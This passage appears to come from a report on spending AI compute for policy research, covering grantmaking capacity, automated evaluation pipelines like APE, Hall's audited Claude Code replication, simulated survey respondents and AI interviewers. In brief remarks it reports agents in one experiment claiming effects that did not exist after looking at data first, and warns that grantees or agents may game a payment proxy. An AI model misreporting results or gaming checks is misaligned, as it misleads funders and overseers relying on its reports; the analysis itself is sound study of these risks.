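Few people do the work of choosing the proxy, reading the audits and resisting a grantee who wants the next instalment. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, put the number of people investigating AI safety grants full time at 30 to 60 worldwide, in a quick estimate. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. According to the blog The Counterfactual, three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team directed $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each.

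Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

Many readers were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that a rival fund hires people for a month or two to give away millions based on common sense. Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can still have a funding gap, for instance because it wants other donors or because its extra spending falls below the foundation's bar. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were already about 28 people working on AI safety for every grantmaker, which he considered a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker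 replied that the number of existing staff is the wrong measure, because much of the job is persuading people to start organisations that don't exist yet.

Others asked why the foundation didn't investigate less. Hazell replied that funders were already less rigorous than a year earlier. One commenter posted a rejection letter saying that the foundation had received over 1,500 applications for the advertised jobs. This suggests that it is short of applicants it trusts, or of managers to train them, more than of applicants in general. Aaron Scher thought the underlying problem was too few strong proposals for the plentiful money available. In that case, more grantmakers would help only if they were good at creating new projects, and he had seen no evidence that would settle this.

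AI labour could ease the shortage, since one pipeline can absorb as much money as hundreds of ordinary grants. The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and agents would raise that limit, but only as far as people can check their work. But a staged grant needs close attention from somebody who understands both the subject and the ways agents cheat. This takes time away from other grants, so a foundation short of such people may give out less money through those grants while it learns.

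### Approving a very large purchase

Cotra described a layered approval process at Open Philanthropy, in which a junior employee's proposal goes up through several managers. This suits small grants, because the person who knows most makes the case and a mistake costs little. But according to Hazell, the people who make the final decision, such as a chief executive, often have no time to investigate for themselves and depend on the grantmaker to explain why a proposal is good.

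A billion-dollar purchase of compute would rely too heavily on that chain. Its success depends on whether AI can do the work and whether the proxy can be trusted, and the senior people would be judging both from a summary of a summary. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't know what a better process would look like.

A staged grant is one possible answer. The foundation's leaders would examine the plan closely once, at the start, and approve the proxy, the auditors, the size of each stage and the stopping rule. Fairly junior staff could then release each instalment after confirming that the results met the conditions. The weakness is that the grantee would know exactly which number triggers a $100 million payment. So the funder should choose the auditors and keep their test questions secret, and the leaders should retain the right to refuse an instalment on grounds they listed in advance.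 With Hobbhahn's figures, the leaders would face the billion-dollar decision only after spending $127 million and seeing three rounds of results.

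## Running automated policy evaluations

AI agents already write papers on questions like the one about a neighbouring state's minimum wage. APE, the University of Zurich project, had generated 1,000 policy evaluations by mid-April 2026. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI research tools, reports that the lab built APE because it believes probably millions of policies around the world never get a rigorous evaluation. The lab also warns that nobody has peer-reviewed the papers and that governments should not base policy on them.

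In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, ran a much narrower experiment. He had one agent update a study he had published in 2020, then had a researcher who had not been involved redo the work by hand. Both experiments use AI labour for policy evaluation, but they give people very different roles.

### How APE produces a paper

In February 2026, a person still started each APE paper by filling in a short form. According to Big Muddy Blog, the form asked for a policy area, a statistical method, a choice of modern or historical data, and how adventurous the search for ideas should be.

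Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does most of the remaining work. At the time, it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. *Project APE*, Social Catalyst Lab's summary of its methods, describes the steps. The agent proposes research questions, and models from other companies help to rank them. It then downloads data through public interfaces, mostly government records, official statistics and surveys. If the data are unavailable, the agent has instructions to switch to another question instead of inventing numbers. Once it has the data, it analyses them and drafts the paper.

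The agent also has to file its research plan before the analysis. The public archive records the time of each file, as SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab* notes, so outsiders can check the order. But the agent could still have looked at the data before it wrote the plan, and the timestamp wouldn't reveal this. The agents in the Gunsilius experiment reported effects that did not exist because they had looked at the data first.

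Each draft then goes through six stages:

1. Several models, working separately, act as advisers and look for serious flaws.
2. A model checks the theory, if the paper has a formal one.
3. A model looks at the tables and figures.
4. A model reviews the prose.
5. Models write referee reports like those an academic journal would commission.
6. Claude Code revises the paper.

The process uses 11 outside models from seven companies, and no model grades its own work. Software also scans the code for fabricated data and reruns the code to see whether the results match the paper. A paper that fails these checks receives "virtual losses", which lower its rating as if it had lost extra matches in the tournament that follows.

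These checks are good at finding invented data and code that doesn't run. They are much worse at establishing that the paper compared the right places over the right years, which is what most of an evaluation's credibility depends on. *HLER* also criticises full automation for producing hypotheses with no basis and for doing too little to check whether a study is feasible.

### Estimating what a policy did

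An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the policy. The most common method in APE papers is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes in a place that adopted the policy with the change in a place that did not. For example, an evaluator might compare a state that introduced a hiring subsidy with a neighbouring state that didn't.

| Share of adults in work | Before | After | Change |
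|---|---|---|---|
| State with the subsidy | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| State without it | 58% | 60% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is (65 − 60) − (60 − 58) = 3 percentage points. This calculation uses the second state's two-point rise as an estimate of how much employment would have risen in the first state without the subsidy. The result is right only if employment would otherwise have risen equally in both states. If the first state was already gaining one point more than its neighbour over each period of this length, the real effect is 2 points.

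Estimates can also be wrong when states adopt a policy at different times. Suppose a subsidy raises employment by 3 points in its first year and a total of 5 points by its second. State A adopts it in year one and state B in year two. An analyst who compares B's change in year two with A's will subtract the 2 points that A gained that year from the subsidy, and will conclude that the subsidy raised employment in B by only 1 point rather than 3. Economists have developed estimators that avoid this mistake, but somebody has to notice that one is needed.

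Another common method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as towns of 10,100 and 9,900 people when only towns above 10,000 receive a grant. If the towns are otherwise alike, a jump in the outcome at the cutoff is the effect of the grant.

### The tournament against published papers

Finished APE papers enter a tournament that also includes recent articles from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model that the lab chose partly because models can favour writing from their own family. It compares two papers without being told who wrote them and picks the better one, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. It is instructed to favour new questions, credible designs (even when the result is "no effect") and frankness about limits, and to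 penalise weak designs and failed checks.

Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute collected the ratings on 13 April 2026. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) leaves out papers that had not yet been in a match.

| | AI papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 981 | 41 |
| Mean Elo rating | 1263 | 1743 |
| Mean conservative TrueSkill score | 12.3 | 27.8 |

Elo ratings come from chess. On the standard formula, a player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

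1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The two means are 480 points apart, which corresponds to odds of about 15.8 to 1 (10^1.2). A paper at the AI mean should therefore beat a paper at the human mean about 6% of the time.

AI papers did better than that in practice. *The Ideation Bottleneck*, also from April, reports that human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, so the AI papers won about 17%. Part of the difference arises because AI papers vary in quality. If half of them were rated 200 points above the AI mean and half 200 points below, the stronger half would win 17% of their matches against an average human paper and the weaker half 2%, or about 9% overall. The tournament may also match human papers with stronger AI papers more often than chance would.

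TrueSkill, a rating system developed at Microsoft, gives each paper an estimated quality μ and an uncertainty σ. The conservative score is μ − 3σ, so a paper with an estimated quality of 25 scores 13 when σ is 4 and 22 when σ is 1. With about 50 matches a day and roughly 1,000 papers, each paper has a match only once every ten days on average. The Elo gap is easier to interpret than the gap in conservative scores, because the 41 human papers have probably had matches more often than most AI papers, which would reduce their uncertainty and widen the conservative-score gap.

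In February, when APE had 264 papers, the AI papers had a win rate of only 3.5%, according to the project's website. The judge then was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the rise to 17% may reflect a more lenient judge as much as better papers. The lab planned to have people evaluate a sample of 1,000 papers, which would be far more informative. Zampa's June 2026 revision still uses the April ratings, and commercially available models have improved considerably since then.

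Another comparison gave the opposite ranking. The economist Serafin Grundl gave AI agents and human economists the same causal inference tasks and had AI models review the results. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that every reviewer model ranked the humans last, behind three AI systems. The median estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme estimates.

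The two results can both be right. The humans and agents in Grundl's study worked on an assigned question, while an APE agent has to find its own and then compete with articles that passed peer review at leading journals. But the results could also show how unreliable LLM judges are across settings, and neither ranking shows which estimates are true. A ministry with no evaluation of its housing grant needs to know whether the estimate is roughly right, even if the paper isn't good enough for the *American Economic Review*. The tournament does not measure whether estimates are right.

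### Weak questions, competent tables

*The Ideation Bottleneck* scores the idea and the execution of each paper separately to find out why AI papers lose to human ones. A model condenses each paper's question and design into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimate the probability that the idea is exceptional. They gave human papers an average of 47% and AI papers 16.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution from the full text, and the gap was much smaller, with human papers at 4.38 out of 5 and AI papers at 3.84.

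The agents were about as thorough as people at checking whether results hold up under different choices of sample or method (3.91 against 3.98). They were worst at explaining why a policy had its effect (3.32 against 4.20). They also had weaker data, which is unsurprising because they could use only publicly available data, while economists who publish in top journals often spend months getting access to tax or health records.

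Only 7 of the 912 AI papers scored above the median human paper on both idea and execution. Another 69 scored above the bottom quarter of human papers on both. Most of the papers, 585, scored above the lowest human marks on both.

The paper attributes 71% of the total quality gap to ideas, a figure it gets by expressing each gap in standard deviations (2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution) and dividing the idea gap by the sum of the two. This does not mean that weak ideas caused 71% of the losses. A paper's position in the tournament correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22). The models that scored the ideas were also trained mostly on management research to predict editorial selection, and every human paper had already passed that kind of selection.

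Still, the finding is what a funder would expect from the design. If choosing the question is the weakest step, people can do that step themselves, since writing a good question and naming the data takes hours, while running the analysis and all its variations takes days.

### Better results on familiar topics

Zampa tested whether agents do better on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. The study uses 1.67 million abstracts of economics papers published since 2000. A language model turns each abstract into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that abstracts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The similarity s between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the subjects diverge.

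For each APE paper, Zampa finds the 100 most similar abstracts and averages

exp((s − 1) / 0.1)

over them. An abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05, so close neighbours dominate. The result is the paper's "literature support". A paper on minimum wages would presumably have a high score, and one on an obscure fishing quota a low one.

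Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support was associated with a rating 45 Elo points higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), controlling for each paper's number of matches and its opponents. Among human papers, the difference was 11 points (−34 to 56), so it could easily be zero.

Forty-five points is a small advantage. It raises a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to 56%, and an average AI paper's chance of beating an average human paper from about 6% to just under 8%. An agent that kept to familiar subjects would close less than a tenth of the gap between average AI and human papers.

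The cause is uncertain as well. Agents may write better papers where their training data contain many examples to follow, or Gemini may score papers higher when their subjects are familiar to it. Zampa argues that such a bias should also help human papers on familiar subjects, and it doesn't seem to. But there are only 41 human papers, and the interval for them includes 45 points, the estimate for AI papers. In Zampa's direct test, the difference between the two groups is statistically clear for the TrueSkill score but not for Elo. Gemini's training data may also include earlier drafts of the human papers, which would make Gemini a poor judge of how original they are.

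An agent's good record of evaluating minimum wage policies is weak evidence that it will do well on the regulation of AI companies, which economists have written far less about.

### A method that looks mechanical

*AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) examined the methods in 592 APE papers. By the papers' own descriptions, 64% used difference-in-differences or a close relative, and 20% used regression discontinuity. By word count, nearly 74% of the APE papers mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times. Only about 35% of comparable working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), where many American economists first release their work, mentioned it.

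He thinks agents gravitate to the method because it looks like plugging numbers into a formula. Given a list of places, the dates they adopted a policy, and an outcome, an agent can get an estimate with a few lines of code. The analyst's harder task is to choose which places make a fair comparison, decide whether their outcomes were moving in parallel before the policy, and handle places that adopted it at different times. Each choice can change the answer, and the output looks equally convincing whether the choices were good or bad.

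Relying on difference-in-differences by habit limits which questions researchers can study. The method suits policies that begin on a known date in some places but not others. It is poorly suited to a constitution that has been in force throughout a country for a century, or to a treaty that every country joined at once. Much governance research concerns institutions like these, or ones that don't exist yet.

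APE's users may have produced part of the imbalance themselves, because in February the project's form asked them to name a method. A funder running a similar pipeline could reduce the imbalance by asking for other designs.

Agents also make it easy to try many versions of an analysis and keep one. Shin (2026) warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that this widens the range of hidden choices behind a published result. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an analysis of 651 APE papers for signs of selective reporting.

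### Hall's update of one study

In 2020, Hall and three co-authors published a study of universal voting by mail, under which officials send every registered voter a ballot. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had adopted it at different times, which made difference-in-differences possible. The study found that turnout rose by about two percentage points and that neither party gained much.

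On 3 January 2026, Hall released an update of this study written by Claude Code. He described the process in Grossmann's interview *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026). He first gave the ordinary version of Claude the old article and its files and asked for a plan, which became a long set of instructions naming the data sources, analyses and software to use. Claude Code then worked through the instructions one part at a time, beginning with an exact reproduction of the published results. It tested each part and reported back, and Hall did little more than tell it to continue.

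The agent finished in under an hour. In Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall says the tokens cost about $10. He thinks a very skilled graduate student would have needed two full days, which would cost $1,040 at $65 an hour.

Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then collected the new data without AI and compared every step with the agent's work. Hall commissioned this audit and helped write its summary, but Straus did the work independently. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science* (Straus and Hall, 2026) reports that the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly. The agent also recorded the correct first election under California's new voting system for 29 of 30 counties. It dated Imperial County's adoption to 2024 instead of 2025, a mistake Straus also made at first because the official website was confusing. Where both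 had collected the same election results, the figures were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999.

The agent's most serious mistake in collecting data was missing six races for governor or senator in Utah and Washington. Unlike the original study, it also measured turnout by votes for president, and it kept poor records of its decisions.

The table gives the estimated effect of mail voting on the Democratic share of the vote, in percentage points.

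| Allowance for each county's own trend | Original study | Claude's update | Straus, same definition | Straus, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Straight-line trend | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Curved trend | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The first column shows how much judgment difference-in-differences can require. The simplest version suggests that mail voting gave the Democrats nearly three extra points. But the counties that adopted it were already becoming more Democratic than the others, and adjusting for this trend removes three-quarters of the estimated effect. An agent that stopped at the simplest version would have greatly overstated a politically contentious effect.

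Correcting the errors in Claude's data only moved the main estimate, in the last row, from 0.3 to 0.4. The instructions had a larger problem. The original study counted a California county as having mail voting once it joined the state's new system. But in 2020 California mailed a ballot to every voter because of the pandemic, whichever system their county used, and it later made this permanent. When Straus counted every California county as having mail voting from 2020 onward, the estimate rose to 0.9.

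The new law also meant that every county in the three states had mail voting after 2020, so the extra elections no longer provided a fair comparison group. Claude followed the old definition and did not mention the law. Hall thinks most human research assistants would have done the same, though an exceptional one would have questioned the instructions.

Claude did worst when it had to go beyond the original design. It skipped the comparison of the effect before and after 2018 that its instructions asked for. It had the data to calculate turnout in 2022 but did not. When asked to try leaving out the 2020 election, it left out 2024 instead. In all the new analyses, it also dropped the allowance for county trends, which had greatly affected the main results. Hall told Grossmann that if a graduate student had brought him this work, he would have asked them to redo it.

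This was close to the easiest case for an agent. The question, method and code already existed, governments published the data in tidy files, and the agent could check its first results against known answers. Hall says the test played to the agent's strengths. Others have since used agents to extend many more published studies. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports new extensions of 923 articles.

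### One supervised study or a thousand papers

Most of Hall's supervision was preparation. He approved each part as it came in and did not notice the missing races or the change in the law, which Straus found later. Hall provided a good question, a design that had passed peer review, and a set of known results to test the agent against, none of which an APE agent starts with.

The time saved depends on how much checking one includes. Straus's audit took several days. At Hall's rate of $65 an hour, three eight-hour days would cost $1,560, which is 50% more than having a student do the update by hand. Nobody would repeat such an audit for every study, but it shows that the saving depends on trusting the agent with work where earlier audits have found it reliable. Hall's audit supports that trust for collecting election results and running a specified regression, but not for designing new analyses.

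Full automation has improved since APE's April ratings. In August 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built a system that writes a paper from a prompt, often just one line. According to Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (2026), Claude chooses the question, writes and timestamps a plan before seeing results, and checks every number and quotation against its source. In *AI economic research is getting really good*, Irwin (2026) calls AI tools "shockingly good" at much of the work economists produce.

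One of Furman's five papers examines whether data centres raise electricity prices. It covers 182 American counties and uses air-pollution permits to date each county's first data centre. It finds no detectable change in household prices over the next six years, with an estimate of about −0.4% and a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval would run from about −1.8% to 1%, but the paper also reports a more cautious range, from −5% to 4.5%. That range includes a rise that households would notice, which a regulator who read only the headline finding could miss. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers and that they do not represent his views.

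Suppose a researcher has 30 working days to spend either reading automated papers or supervising studies. If she read one automated paper a day, at APE's April standard, she could expect to find two or three that match the top three-quarters of the journal articles on both idea and execution, since 76 of the 912 did. If she supervised studies, spending one day setting up each and two checking it, she would finish ten. Supervision would produce more papers of that standard if more than a quarter of the ten reached it. That seems likely when she chooses questions she knows well, but one successful update by Hall is not enough to estimate the rate. The comparison would also change if an LLM judge could reliably pick out the best automated papers for her to read.

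However, researchers cannot supervise an evaluation of each of the millions of unevaluated policies. Supervising a thousand evaluations, at three days each, would take one researcher 13 years. A government could use an automated pipeline on that scale to decide which policies deserve a proper study, provided it treats the estimates as leads and accepts that the pipeline will miss some harmful policies and flag some harmless ones. Cutting a programme because of a single automated estimate would be much riskier.

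Hall suggests a use between these two, turning important studies into "living" research that agents update whenever new data arrive. An expert would design the study once, and each update would cost a few dollars. This suits questions that recur on a schedule, such as what happens after each election or annual budget. Someone would have to check before each update that the original comparison still holds, because a law like California's can remove the comparison group without causing an error in the code.

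## Simulating populations and interviewing people at scale

An agent that evaluates policies can only use existing data. No existing survey shows how voters would react to a levy that a government is still drafting, or what reasons they would give. More compute could provide this evidence in two ways. A research programme can question simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular person or type of person, or have an AI system interview real people.

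### From a profile to an estimate

To simulate a survey, a researcher first builds a profile of each respondent. The profile may list a few demographic facts, such as age, education and party, or contain a long record of what a real person has said. A simulated respondent that copies one real person is called a digital twin. The researcher then puts the profile into a prompt, tells the model to answer as that person, and adds the survey question. Software repeats this for every profile and combines the answers, usually with weights that make the mix of ages and regions match the population.

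The last step is to compare the result with real answers to the same question. A simulation can get the average right and individuals wrong. For example, if half the population supports a levy, a simulation could also show 50% support but attribute it to the wrong people. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise notes that a matching average doesn't establish that the differences between groups are right.

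*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised in November 2026 using a newer model) reports the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their experience of arrest. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and played economic games for real money. A model then predicted each person's survey answers from their interview.

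The original version became famous for an accuracy of 85%, a figure adjusted for how consistently people answer. The researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later, then divided the model's rate of matching a person's first answers by the person's own rate of matching them. The model's unadjusted rate was therefore below 85%. The table applies the same calculation to the 2026 figures.

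| Method | First answers matched | Divided by people's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75% on this measure, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Long interviews improve predictions a great deal, but demographic facts, which are all that a cheap simulation uses, barely improve on the most common answer. In the economic games, even the interviews did not help. No prompted simulation predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, which matters for policies that depend on what people do with their money.

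### New questions, small groups and other countries

The General Social Survey covers settled attitudes that often come up in a two-hour conversation. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and give the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article. Each answer scored 1 minus the error as a share of the scale, so an error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for the model given no information about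 the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20, on a scale where 1 means the twins sort people from low to high perfectly and 0 means no match. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a ministry using them would get less accurate information about some of the people it already hears from least.

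People tend to keep whichever option a form has already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, which was probably described in their model's training data, but not in a newly designed one. This is the most worrying result for new policies. The twins' answers were also more favourable than those of their human counterparts to paying taxes for better health care, regulating fees, and hiring by algorithm. A government using twins to test support for any of these would overestimate it.

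Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Results were more encouraging in the revised study by Park and colleagues, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. Basing simulations on both interviews and survey answers, rather than on demographic facts, roughly halved most of the distortions. The accuracy gap between political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, the same as the gap in people's own consistency.

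The simulations still exaggerated experimental effects, though. Across five experiments, the median simulated effect was 4.9 times the human one even with the richest profiles, and 8.2 times with demographic facts. The number of people an experiment needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so a researcher who planned a trial using an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. In one experiment, the treatment had no detectable effect on people, but simulations based on demographic facts produced a significant positive effect, and those based on survey answers produced a significant negative one.

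Group averages are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model and 50% for guessing. The system was less helpful in predicting the size of those differences. On questions kept out of its training, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used instead.

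Results are less reliable across cultures. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models reproduced most demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural ones. Models also do poorly at simulating trust. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), twins expressed much less distrust of the health system than real people did, by about 1.4 standard deviations on two questions. A health department planning a vaccination campaign would want to know about that distrust.

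### A platform that runs the whole experiment

Simulated people can also interact with one another. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes S-Researcher, a platform that turns a question in ordinary language into a simulated society. It writes a description of the scenario, draws a graph of which actions can trigger which others, and generates the simulation code from the graph. It then runs the agents, analyses the results and drafts a report. A researcher can step in at any stage. The system can run 100,000 agents at once, and one round takes just under an hour.

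The platform's three case studies provide different amounts of evidence. In the first, 100 agents on a grid influenced their neighbours' tastes and politics. Neighbours grew more alike while the grid as a whole stayed diverse, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod's theory predicts. Wang and colleagues emphasise that they gave the agents no social theory, but the set-up made similar neighbours more likely to interact. That is the central assumption of Axelrod's model, so the result is not very surprising.

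The second study simulated 221 Chinese classrooms to find out whether teachers give more attention to pupils who express themselves well, get good marks or come from wealthier families. The simulation supported the first explanation, as did a regression on real survey data. But the ranking of pupils simulated under that explanation had a correlation of only 0.15 with the real ranking, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the other two. The simulated classrooms were also too rigid, with only 1.8% of pupils who received little attention later receiving a lot, compared with 16.6% in the survey.

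The third study is the most convincing because Wang and colleagues repeated it with 120 people. Each player in a group decided how much money to put into a shared pot after seeing a leader's contribution, which the leader had either chosen or been forced to make. Agents and people both gave more when the leader gave more, and also when the leader had been forced. Across the six versions of the game, the agents' average contributions correlated with people's at 0.915.

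A high correlation across six averages can hide large errors in effect size. The leader's contribution had a standardised effect of 0.79 on the agents and 0.49 on the people. Forcing the leader had an effect of 0.10 on the agents and 0.25 on the people. A government using such a model to choose between a mandatory and a voluntary scheme would underestimate how much that choice matters. Wang and colleagues also report that the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. They recommend including human participants in any research on variation, intentions or extreme behaviour.

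### When 100,000 answers are worth 100

Suppose that exactly 50% of adults support a levy on data centres, and that a model simulates 100,000 of them with a systematic error of five percentage points, so that it reports 55%. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to sample size, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100,000) = 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval runs from 54.7% to 55.3%, which looks extremely precise but excludes the true value. Simulating a million adults would narrow the interval further but leave the error at five points.

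A random sample of 100 real people has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), which is also five points. The 100,000 simulated answers are therefore about as accurate as 100 real ones. Simulation did worse in the studies by Peng and colleagues, who calculate that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten real people.

A small human sample can correct the error. The researcher asks 500 randomly chosen people the question and also simulates those same 500. Suppose 49% of the real people support the levy, but 54% of their simulations do. The model overestimates support by five points in this sample, so the researcher subtracts five points from the 55% for the whole simulated population and gets 50%.

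That removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily beat ignoring the simulation. The correction is itself uncertain because it comes from only 500 people, and it is very uncertain if the model is often wrong about individuals. A better method gives the simulation a weight that depends on r, the correlation between real and simulated answers. If R is the real average for the 500, M is their simulated average and S is the simulated average for everyone, the estimate is approximately

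R + r × (S − M).

With r = 0.2, this gives 49 + 0.2 × (55 − 54) = 49.2%. The table shows how many real respondents would give the same precision without simulation, assuming real and simulated answers vary equally.

| Correlation, r | 500 people with the full correction | 500 people with the weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 313 | 521 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 667 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 1,389 |

At the correlation Peng and colleagues found, 100,000 simulated answers add the equivalent of 21 real people, and the full correction does more harm than good. Higher correlations are possible. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a method for pooling real and simulated choices that improved efficiency by 25% to 80% in two marketing studies. But the richest profiles need long interviews. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so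 100,000 such profiles would cost $6 million in payments alone. Spending that much makes sense only if many studies can share the panel.

The human respondents also have to answer the new question, because a correction measured last year on attitudes to income tax may be wrong for a levy on data centres. A sample of 500 people is too small to correct the estimates for every group. If 5% of them are farmers, the average for those 25 farmers has a standard error of ten points.

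### AI systems that interview real people

An AI interviewer avoids these problems because the answers come from people. It asks prepared questions and writes its own follow-ups. Finding and paying participants usually costs far more than the computation. If a model asks 30 questions and rereads an average of 5,000 tokens of instructions and conversation before each one, the reading costs $1.20 on Claude Fable 5.2, even without caching.

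Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, whom it recruited through crowdworking platforms and interviewed for 10 to 15 minutes about AI in their work. Claude drafted the interview plan, staff edited it, and Claude then ran the interviews and helped to analyse them. Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at least 5 out of 7. In the interviews, 65% said that AI mainly worked alongside them rather than doing tasks for them, but only 47% of tasks in the company's records of Claude conversations were of that kind. The two samples differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a better interviewer can't make people's accounts of themselves accurate.

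The company then invited everyone with a Claude account. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. No team could have run that many interviews by hand so quickly, or read them all, so Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The participants were active users who chose to talk to an AI company's product about AI, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Researchers can use the interviews to learn what kinds of hopes and fears users have, but increasing the number of volunteers from 800 to 80,000 doesn't make the sample any better for measuring how common those views are among the public.

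The choice of sample can greatly affect a survey's results. In a separate survey, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to question 51,993 Americans, with responses weighted to match the population. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. A study of users alone would miss this difference, however many people it interviewed.

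Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, independently compared AI interviewers with human ones. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat about asking for help with academic work, with either a trained but non-expert person or a small open-weight model running on the researchers' own computers. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The researchers analysed 41 interviews.

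| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI system collected more text mainly because it took three seconds to write a question, while people took 39. The difference in specificity could easily be due to chance, but with so few participants, the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points. The researchers discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages. The comparison provides little evidence about expert interviewers or in-person conversations, where people can build trust.

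In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used the method to study views on migration to Germany. Supporters of two parties gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale of how far to restrict immigration, averaging 5.2 for the Social Democrats and about 6.5 for the liberal FDP. In the interviews, social cohesion took up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said about migration, compared with 9% for the FDP's supporters. The scale does not measure that difference, which an official looking for a compromise could use.

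The study also lost many participants, and only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview ended up in the analysis. The software failed to link about a quarter of respondents' interviews to their survey answers, and others dropped out, most often when they had to speak rather than type. Many of those who finished said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. In a trial run, instructions that had worked well for GPT-4o led GPT-5 to ask too many follow-up questions, so the researchers kept GPT-4o. A programme that repeats its interviews every year needs to test each new model before switching, because a new interviewer may change people's answers even when their opinions have stayed the same.

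In the largest randomised test of AI interviewing, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,000 applicants for real jobs, with human recruiters making every final decision. Applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person, and those hired were no less productive. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that 80% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. But about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Unlike members of the public discussing a tax proposal, job applicants also have a strong reason to finish an interview and give full answers.

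### Uses in policy work

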